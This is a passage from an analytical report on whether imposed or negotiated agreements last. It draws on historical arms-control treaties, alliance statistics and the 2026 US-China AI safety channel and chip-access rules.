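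Argentina and Brazil went further and inspected each other. Both had run secret nuclear programmes under military governments. In 1991, under elected governments, they created a joint agency, ABACC, which accounts for their nuclear material and sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects both countries, so outsiders do not have to rely on what the two report about each other.

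The arrangement gives each country experts who know what to look for, because they work with similar technology at home. It has also worked when a country had industrial secrets to protect. Brazil did not want inspectors to see the full design of its uranium centrifuges, and in 2004 it reached a compromise with the IAEA that kept part of the machines out of view but still let inspectors account for the uranium.

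Argentina and Brazil were close to equal in nuclear technology, and neither needed the other's permission to buy essential equipment. ABACC, their joint inspection agency, is therefore better evidence that rivals can share inspection than that a dominant state would submit to it. A follower in AI could train inspectors, but threatening to close its own sites would be less effective if the leader already knew much of what was inside them.

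### A joint proposal from Chinese and Western researchers

Some Chinese experts are interested in technical verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that AI systems could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Others besides the developers could hold these records, because cryptography could prove that an event took place without revealing the model or its data. A follower could use these records to check a leader.

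Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. The paper recommends turning broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, a limit on the computing used in one training run can be tested, while "Neither country will build dangerous AI" is too vague to verify.

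They discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and regard the three approaches as complementary. They do not present any of them as ready for immediate use between the two countries. The mechanisms are at different stages of development, and finding arrangements that both sides would accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry.

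The evidence supports this caution about how close the technical problem is to being solved. Harack and colleagues' forecast for data centres depended on years of serious work. On 28 July 2026, a year after that forecast, leading figures from the major AI developers were still asking the US government to support the development of verification tools, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

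Shih and colleagues also want research on verification that both countries can trust. Joint work could begin before the two governments agree on any limit, since engineers can test a monitoring device on an unimportant model in a data centre with no secrets. Each side could try to fool the device and share what it found. If American engineers developed the device alone, Chinese officials would have to take its reliability on trust.

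## What history shows about imposed and negotiated agreements

No government has yet been subject to a binding limit on AI development, so the closest evidence on how long such limits last comes from arms control and military alliances. Five attempts to control weapons, each with one side well ahead, cover most of the range from imposed to negotiated agreements.

| Agreement | How the weaker side came to accept it | Who verified | How long it held |
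|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament of Germany, 1919 | Under threat of invasion | Allied inspectors, until 1927 | About 15 years, with violations throughout |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | By negotiation | Each navy watched the others | About 14 years |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | It refused | A proposed international authority | It never began |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mostly by choice, sometimes under pressure | International inspectors, mainly in states without nuclear weapons | Since 1970 |
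| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | By negotiation, under heavy sanctions | International inspectors | About two years with all its members |

### Disarming Germany

The Treaty of Versailles is one of the clearest cases of an imposed agreement. The Allies wrote the terms without the Germans, kept up a naval blockade, and threatened to invade if Germany did not sign. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers, banned conscription, tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas, and barred German troops from the Rhineland, along the country's western border.

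From 1920 an Allied commission sent hundreds of officers into Germany. They oversaw the destruction of millions of rifles and tens of thousands of machine guns and artillery pieces, although German officials delayed their visits and hid weapons from them. The German army moved some of its forbidden work to countries the inspectors had no right to enter. It trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews at Kazan under secret arrangements with the Soviet Union, and a front company in the Netherlands designed submarines.

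The Allies still knew a good deal about the cheating. When the commission reported serious violations around the end of 1924, the Allies delayed leaving the occupied zone around Cologne. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed the army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, denounced them in the German parliament. The Allies still withdrew the inspectors a few weeks later. Britain wanted good relations and a German economic recovery. The United States had never ratified the treaty. France had learned from occupying the Ruhr in 1923 how expensive it was to coerce Germany with little help.

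Adolf Hitler announced an air force and conscription in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35 percent the size of Britain's, which excused part of Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles. In March 1936, German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland, and nobody drove them out.

In Young's account, members of an imposed order conform only while the dominant actor can make them. This fits the treaty's outcome but not quite its timing. The Allies were still far stronger than Germany when they stopped inspecting it in 1927, so they lost the will to enforce the treaty before they lost the power to do so. Germany also had little to lose by breaking it. The treaty had described German disarmament as a first step towards limits on everyone's weapons, and Germany cited the absence of those limits when it left the world disarmament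 conference in 1933.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the five largest naval powers agreed on unequal limits for battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five powers scrapped dozens of these ships, many of them unfinished, and agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years.

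Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 and got 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Herbert Yardley's American codebreaking office was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, and one from late November 1921 showed that Tokyo would accept 60 percent if it had to. The Americans held out, and Japan gave way in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

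A leader that knows a follower's lowest acceptable terms can offer barely more than that. In the earlier example, a follower that could get 8 outside an agreement stayed, without being threatened, in one worth 9 to it. If the leader had known this and offered 8.1, the follower would still have consented, but a very small change in its interests would have made it want to leave. Japan's position was probably better than this, because the promise about fortifications made it much safer in its own waters. But Yardley published the story in 1931, his book sold well in Japan, and naval officers there already resented the ratio.

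Coe and Vaynman point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 needed no inspectors because battleships are hard to hide. Japan and Italy still built some cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit, and all the navies competed in the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. In 1934 Japan demanded limits equal to those of the United States and Britain. They refused, so Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

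The treaty imposed on Germany and the one negotiated with Japan lasted about equally long, and both ended as the wider peace between the great powers broke down. The weaker party's behavior differed more. Germany cheated from the beginning, while Japan mostly kept to the battleship limits and left openly, which gave the others time to prepare. In these two cases, consent may have improved compliance more than it prolonged the agreement, though the visibility of battleships surely helped compliance too.

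### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect countries for secret projects. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

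Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto, since the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

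The Baruch and Gromyko proposals would each have left the other side vulnerable for a time. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own project and show inspectors its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their bombs. If the United States had then changed its mind, it would have kept its monopoly and known which Soviet sites to bomb. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without any way to know whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Even full disarmament would not have made the two equal, because the Americans would still have known how to make a bomb.

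Powell's work suggests breaking such an exchange into small steps. That would have been difficult with an arsenal of only about ten bombs, because each one mattered a great deal. Joseph Stalin also probably would not have accepted any sequence. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The failure is good evidence that the order of steps can be an obstacle, but not that a better order would have produced a treaty.

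The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and could not turn it into an agreement. To impose one, it would have had to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and short of war it could only restrict the materials. From 1944 the United States and Britain bought up as much of the world's good uranium ore as they could. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked ore. The Soviet Union found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe that its army occupied. Forecasts that China is decades away from making its own advanced chips rest on a similar judgement about a scarce input, although a chip factory is much harder to replace than a mine.

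### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together. It lets the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and bars all other members from having them. In return, the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

Verification is just as unequal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the countries without nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states open only the civilian sites they choose. Wasil and colleagues describe how the agency's board also favours stronger countries, with 13 of its 35 seats going to those with advanced nuclear technology. The other members elect the remaining 22 for two-year terms. The agency can report a violation, but only the UN Security Council, where each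 of the five has a veto, can order sanctions or authorise force.

The NPT has nevertheless lasted since 1970. Its members could have let it lapse after 25 years, but they extended it indefinitely. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, and only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined.

Most NPT members would lose something by leaving. A country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours give it up too, and it can buy reactors and fuel more easily. Some members also had a strong ally to satisfy. In the 1970s the United States used its alliance with South Korea to stop a secret weapons programme there, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. Countries like that joined partly by consent and partly under pressure, and it is hard to say which has kept them in.

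The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, which makes it look more demanding than it is. Most members could not have built a bomb or did not want one, so they gave up little by promising not to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would judge the treaty by the few dozen members that had the industry to build one, such as Germany, Japan and Sweden. Those countries' continued restraint is impressive, but several of them were also under American protection.

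The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have been less faithful to their own commitment, which was to pursue disarmament. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these agreements, New START, was already in trouble when Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024. Russia had halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, though both countries said they would respect the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without any treaty limit.

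Other NPT members have protested without leaving. They failed to agree on a final document with the five recognized nuclear-weapon states at the review conferences of 2015 and 2022, and many of them signed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. An unequal agreement can evidently last despite much resentment if the weaker members value one another's compliance as well as the leaders'.

### The Iran nuclear deal

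Iran faced years of sanctions after its secret nuclear work was exposed in 2002. In 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The deal was designed to give the other countries time to respond if Iran broke it. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

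The IAEA verified compliance and had unusually close access, including to the factories that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration argued that the deal restricted the nuclear programme too little and ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Critics also feared secret work that inspectors would miss. Better verification might have addressed that fear, but the other objections were about things Iran had never promised.

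Iran kept complying for about a year, then broke the limits one at a time. European governments wanted to save the deal, but they could not make European companies trade with Iran. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there to avoid American penalties. Keohane's argument that members maintain useful institutions after the leader weakens does not cover this case, where the leader had not weakened and was punishing those who stayed.

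When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, it lost the power to trigger the clause that would bring back UN sanctions. It tried to do so in August 2020, but 13 of the 15 members of the Security Council objected, most because it was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany used the same clause successfully five years later.

By June 2025, little remained of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and had about 440 kilograms of it. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate obligations under the NPT. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for the uranium. UN sanctions returned in late September, over Russian and Chinese objections. On 18 October, when the UN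 resolution supporting the deal was due to expire, Iran declared that it was no longer bound by any of the deal's limits.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is one of the closest historical parallels to an AI agreement in which the dominant party joins, receives good evidence of compliance and still withdraws. The inspectors, the limits and the Iranian government were much the same before and after the United States left in May 2018, so its withdrawal is the most likely reason Iran stopped complying. Enforcement can also make verification harder, as the attacks of 2025 damaged Iran's nuclear programme but left outsiders without most of their knowledge of it.

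### What large samples of agreements show

Researchers have compared hundreds of alliances and ceasefires to see which ones last and what happens when one party is much stronger. Few of these studies cover arms limits.

In *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), the political scientist James Morrow compared 88 alliances between states of similar rank with 76 between a major and a minor power, all from the 19th and 20th centuries. He argued that in an unequal alliance, the major power offers protection in exchange for something else, such as bases or support for its policies. In his data, the unequal alliances lasted longer on average. He also found that alliances were more likely to end during five-year periods in which a member's power was changing. Scott Bennett re-examined the question in 1997 with 207 alliances and did not find that unequal ones lasted longer.

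*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examines how alliances end as well as when. It covers 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed from 1816 to 1989. Of these, 105 ended because a member broke or renounced them, 75 because the members negotiated new obligations, 47 because they reached their planned end, and 33 because a member lost its independence. The other 44 were still in force or had been replaced by a new alliance with the same main obligations.

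How an alliance ended matters when durability is measured in years, because a short agreement may be one that its members kept. Alliances that ran to their planned end lasted 7.9 years on average, and those that ended in a violation lasted 8.8.

Leeds and Savun used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of an alliance affects its risk of ending in a given year, if it has survived until then.

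| Feature of the alliance | Kind of ending | Change in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has changed by over 10 percent | Violation or renegotiation | +88% |
| A member's political institutions have changed | Violation or renegotiation | +53% |
| A member faces a much smaller outside threat | Violation or renegotiation | +62% |
| A member has made a new alliance elsewhere | Violation or renegotiation | +226% |
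| One major and one minor power | Violation | −59% |
| The agreement also covers non-military matters | Violation | −62% |
| Each democratic member | Violation | −55% |
| Each step up in required military coordination | Violation | +102% |
| Ratification as a formal treaty | Violation | No significant effect |

They present the figures for democracy and coordination as the effect of going from the lowest value to the highest, but their coefficients imply that each figure is the effect of a single step on a three-level scale. They also warn that the 226 percent figure is probably misleading, because some states look for a new ally when they already want to leave the old one.

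If there were an 8 percent chance each year that a member of an equal alliance would break it, the risk for a similar unequal alliance would be about 3.3 percent. Over ten years, the chance of a violation would be 57 percent for the equal alliance and 28 percent for the unequal one. But Leeds and Savun's coefficients also imply that a shift in power multiplies the risk of violation by about 2.5, so an unequal alliance in which power has shifted is about as likely to end in violation as an equal one in which it has not.

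The published version, *Terminating Alliances*, asks whether states keep their promises whatever happens or only while the promises suit them, and finds some of both. States are more likely to violate an agreement when circumstances change, but also when breaking it would do them little harm. The result on linked issues is encouraging for proposals that combine safety rules with access to chips or shared benefits. Ratification seems to protect an agreement less than one might hope. The Iran deal was never ratified as a treaty, and these figures give little reason to think that ratification alone would have saved it.

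In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) examine why some ceasefires last and others fail. They find that ceasefires reached under outside pressure are significantly more likely to collapse. Ceasefires last longer after wars in which the fighting consistently went one way, which leaves both sides with a clearer idea of what more fighting would bring. Werner and Yuen conclude that getting the terms right may matter more than any monitoring, rewards or penalties in the agreement, because a government that expects better terms from another war has a reason to start one.

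Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, seem to find the opposite. They compared how long peace lasted after every ceasefire in wars between states from 1914 to 2001, allowing for other influences such as changes in the balance of power and past conflicts. Peace lasted longer when the victor replaced the loser's government at the end of the war. This effect faded over time if the victor installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. E-IR's *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* adds that replacing the government kept the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

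### Why the findings seem to conflict

Werner and Yuen's "imposed" ceasefires result from outside pressure, which can stop a war without changing what either side wants or what it thinks it could win. The "imposed" ceasefires of Lo and colleagues do change the loser's aims, because the victor replaces the government and so removes the people most likely to resume the war. Most of Morrow's unequal alliances were bargains that the weaker state could have declined, so they are evidence for the exchange that Lake describes but provide little evidence about coercion.

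The severity of outside pressure also seems to matter. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of pressure on states at war between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires that broke down, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Pechenkina argues that any outside pressure leaves at least one side dissatisfied, but that side will try to change the terms by negotiation if another war would be very damaging. Restrictions on chips are economic pressure, so her results offer little support for them, although no sanction in her sample withheld anything quite like advanced chips.

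Germany's two defeats fit this explanation. After 1918 the Allies imposed terms and left the country to a government that had not chosen them. After 1945 they occupied the country and rebuilt its institutions, and the western part became an ally. Few supporters of an AI agreement would want to make it last this way, and occupation is not an option against a nuclear power.

Even where peace is achievable, it is a narrow measure of success, because a defeated country may stay at peace with the victor without cooperating on anything else. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke found that replacing a foreign government damaged relations with it more often than it improved them. According to a review of their work for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, such interventions also greatly increase the risk of civil war, and installed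 leaders disappoint the countries that backed them because leaders change on both sides, the two sides' interests drift apart, and old disputes return.

### The agreements nobody can count

Strong states presumably prefer to impose agreements where they expect them to work, so imposed agreements could last more often than negotiated ones even if imposition had no effect. Suppose there are 50 easy disputes, in which 80 percent of agreements last, and 50 hard ones, in which 40 percent do, whether the agreements are imposed or negotiated. If strong states impose agreements in 40 of the easy disputes and ten of the hard ones, 36 of the 50 imposed agreements (72 percent) will last. Only 24 of the 50 negotiated agreements (48 percent) will last, because most of them are in hard disputes.

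The bias can also run the other way and make imposed agreements look weaker than they are. If states use force only after persuasion has failed, imposed agreements will be concentrated in the worst disputes. Pechenkina tried to correct for this by comparing ceasefires that were as similar as possible except for the pressure. Her results held, but matching cannot account for differences that researchers are unable to measure, such as a government's private determination. Leeds and Savun also acknowledge that friendly states may be more likely to link several issues in one agreement, in which case the friendship might explain why they keep it.

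Failed negotiations distort the comparison further because they leave no treaty to count. The Baruch Plan, for example, appears in none of these samples. Suppose that 100 attempts to negotiate produce 40 agreements, of which 30 last, while 100 attempts to impose produce 90 agreements, of which 50 last. A researcher who counts treaties would find a success rate of 75 percent for negotiation and 56 percent for imposition. A government choosing between the two would care about the success rate per attempt, which is 30 percent for negotiation and 50 percent for imposition. Negotiated treaties could therefore be more likely to last even if an attempt to negotiate is less likely to produce a lasting treaty. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has a list of failed attempts from which to calculate the real ones.

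Statistics about existing treaties are therefore most useful to governments that already expect to reach one and want to know how to design it. They are much less useful for deciding whether to seek consent at all. The five cases have the same problem, since historians remember them for being important or instructive, and a different five might suggest different lessons. The disputes over inspections in Iraq and over Russia's 9M729 missile, for instance, would make verification look more decisive than the Iran deal does.

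### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI changes much faster than the technologies in these cases. A battleship took years to build, so a treaty with two years' notice gave everyone time to react, but a frontier data centre can be built in four months. In Leeds and Savun's model, a change of over 10 percent in a member's share of world power is enough to endanger an alliance. Such a change takes years for most states, while the gap between leading and following AI models can change by a similar proportion in a few months. If the same relationship holds for AI, which nobody has tested, the stability that comes from inequality would not last as long.

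AI also differs from these cases in who owns it. The governments that signed the 1922 naval treaty owned their battleships and could order their navies to scrap them. Private companies own most frontier AI, so a government would have to bind them by law and might face their opposition at home. The Iran deal is the closest of the five cases, because it depended on investment from companies that no signatory could command. AI companies might also agree on restraint before their governments do, which no shipyard or arms factory did in these cases.

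An agreement to give up existing AI systems would be much harder to verify than Germany's disarmament under the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. Inspectors in Germany could watch a gun being cut up, and the IAEA can weigh uranium, but a developer can secretly copy a trained model and then delete the original in front of witnesses. Large clusters of chips can still be counted. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent is clearly for civilian use, and uranium enriched to 90 percent is clearly for weapons. Limits on training compute are meant to provide a similar scale for AI, but better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can do.

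An AI agreement might last longer if governments came to fear that advanced AI could endanger the state that builds it, which is the fear behind Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. This would give them a motive for restraint that none of the five agreements could rely on. A bomb in storage does not threaten its owner, so the Soviet Union in 1946 had good reason to want one.

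## What agreements between states show so far

States have made AI safety agreements only since about 2023, so it is too early to know how well these agreements survive a shift in power. It is easier to see which agreements the United States has been willing to join and what it has kept out of them.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round of talks before Joe Biden left office eight months later. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration later started new talks with China that have gone somewhat further.

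### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a plan for a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

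The talks began in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. By the end of that week, Trump and Xi had met in Washington and agreed to the system.

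ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost clause for clause. The two countries would start a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November ("by November" in the American version) and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The most visible difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

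In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi reached an understanding about military AI at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the following week that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". He may have been describing the "minimum guardrails" mentioned in earlier reports. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side included the understanding in a written statement. The Lima commitment covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

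TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They would first have to decide which operations the understanding covers and how much a human has to do. For example, an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is formally involved in the decision.

The next step after Shenzhen was another round of the dialogue, which the two governments had set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, in the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would be a harder subject than incidents because such requirements could delay a company's products.

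### What the two governments have left undefined

Neither the September texts nor the published accounts of Bessent's speech define an incident or provide for verification. As late as 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

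Outside experts have suggested some answers. Most of the experts below spoke to VOA for its article *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, wrote to the news agency AFP.

| Open question | What the governments have said | What outsiders suggest |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | It should be "serious" | Possibly a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash (Wu) |
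| When must a country report one? | Nothing public | When an agent enters the other country's systems without permission (Paul Triolo), or when there is serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan) |
| Who answers? | Nothing public | Technical staff at existing safety institutes or new regulators (Triolo) |
| What happens next? | Nothing public | The leaders should hear quickly if nuclear command systems are affected (Melanie Sisson) |

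A government also has to learn about an incident before it can report one. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some US states have such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The White House Accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but doesn't require them to notify a regulator.

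Lee and Hedlin see the opposite problem in China. Its government has ample authority over companies but divides it among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best-qualified people work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin think both governments must fix these problems at home before the channel can carry much information.

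A warning channel may still need less verification than a limit on development, because a government sometimes has its own reasons to report. In an invented example, admitting an accident does a government 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while having the other side mistake the accident for an attack does 10. If a prompt report would prevent that mistake, the government is better off reporting whenever it thinks the chance of the mistake is above 20 percent.

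An AI agent that shuts down a hospital in the other country probably meets that condition, but an accident inside a laboratory at home probably doesn't, because the other side may never notice it. Sisson's two main kinds of incident are deliberate attacks and unexpected behaviour during AI research. If the two governments adopt a definition that broad, they will be promising each other reports they have little reason to make and nobody can check.

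Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. In the example, if better protection halved the harm the government suffers from reporting, the government would report whenever the chance of a mistake was above 10 percent. The two sides could therefore make the agreement easier to keep by deciding together what a report may leave out.

### How an expected lead affects the talks

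Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions about AI, as The Straits Times reported. Bessent had gone further in May, saying he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead.

But the same confidence makes Trump unwilling to offer more. After the Washington summit, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also ruled out slowing down. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

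These remarks partly answer Qian's question in Washington about how large the lead would have to be. A lead that seems comfortable may be enough for talks that require the leader to give up little, but Trump gave the lead itself as his reason for refusing anything more. The remarks are also all by and about the leading side while it was ahead, so they can't be compared with how it would behave if it were behind.

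Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", roughly two to three times what the published measurements suggest. He may know about unreleased models that outsiders cannot measure. If he doesn't, American willingness to talk is based partly on an overestimate, and a strong Chinese release could change that willingness. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he says complicates any talks on cooperation. He suspects that September's modest results are already close to the most the relationship allows.

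China could have refused the channel without losing anything it already had, so the agreement rests on consent as defined earlier. But in May Bessent spoke of a wider ambition, to put "US best practices, US values" into the arrangements and then roll them out to the world.

### How little two months can show

The channel was about two months old at the end of November 2026, and almost any agreement lasts that long. Suppose a sturdy agreement has an 8 percent chance of failing each year and a fragile one 50 percent, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely.

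| Time without a failure | Chance a sturdy agreement lasts this long | Chance a fragile one does | Observer's belief that it is sturdy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 99% | 89% | 53% |
| Two years | 85% | 25% | 77% |
| Five years | 66% | 3% | 95% |

Two months without a failure should therefore do little to change anyone's mind. The table also overstates the evidence for the channel, because a government can hardly violate an agreement that does not yet define its duties. One serious incident, whether reported promptly or concealed, would be much more informative than another year without one.

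The two leaders' personal relationship may be holding the agreement up. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Leeds and Savun's work on alliances gives reason to worry about the agreement once one of them leaves office. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the new working-level contacts as an effort to make relations less dependent on the two men (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Chayes and Chayes would expect such contacts to help once they become routine.

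A trade dispute could test the channel sooner, because the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and they keep talking about AI, that would be better evidence that the channel will last than anything so far.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and outside the talks, Washington announced a restriction on remote access to chips, aimed at the Chinese practice of renting American chips abroad. The new rule requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents computing power of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

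The limit in the US rule on remote access to AI chips abroad is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at full speed, that many chips would take about 15 days to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The rule therefore still lets Chinese companies train some models abroad without a licence, but not frontier models. It counts data centres together if they share work, so a company cannot escape the limit by spreading one training run over several sites.

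Washington also put pressure on third countries. Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports or blacklist the companies involved. Defenders of dominance have this kind of enforcement in mind. In one respect it goes further than Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, because these countries had no agreed safety standard to meet in return for access.

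The rule may also help the United States learn more about other countries' computing. Suppliers have to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers and who owns those customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre's refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. Malaysia's trade minister had already announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A verifier of an AI agreement would want much the same information. If American officials can get it through their suppliers and Chinese officials cannot, control of the chip supply will bring the United States closer to being a sole verifier.

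The rule has not yet produced an imposed compact, because Washington has not offered to restore the lost access in exchange for any promise about safety. Bessent leads the dialogue with China, and the Commerce Department described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" his department and the National Security Council. The same officials could presumably have offered that trade, but they kept the two subjects apart.

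China did not make the link either. On 6 November, ten days before the announcement, Vice Premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" to Bessent about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Beijing objected again when the rule came out, but Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI safety. This fits the sceptics' expectation that rivals can keep up a low-stakes exchange while competing over everything else. The evidence would be stronger if the rule had been in force for months when they met, but it was due to take effect that same day.

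Imposed controls also have a mixed record. The new rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and that was never enforced. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the Commerce Department's unusual account of who wrote the new rule points to a split between agencies over whether to issue it. A dominant state's rules can lapse because its own officials disagree, even if its power hasn't changed.

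Chips may also have become a weaker incentive. The United States allows Chinese companies to buy one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence, but Bessent has noted a "paucity of orders". He thinks China wants to build its own industry and is many years behind. If China has decided to do without American chips, it has less reason to make concessions for them, even if it is behind.

### Who may use American models

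In 2026, Washington extended its export controls from chips to AI models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system in which American officials use these controls to decide which models companies may release to everyone, which they may offer only to approved users, and which they may not release. One reason was the suspicion that groups in China could use advanced American models to attack American infrastructure.

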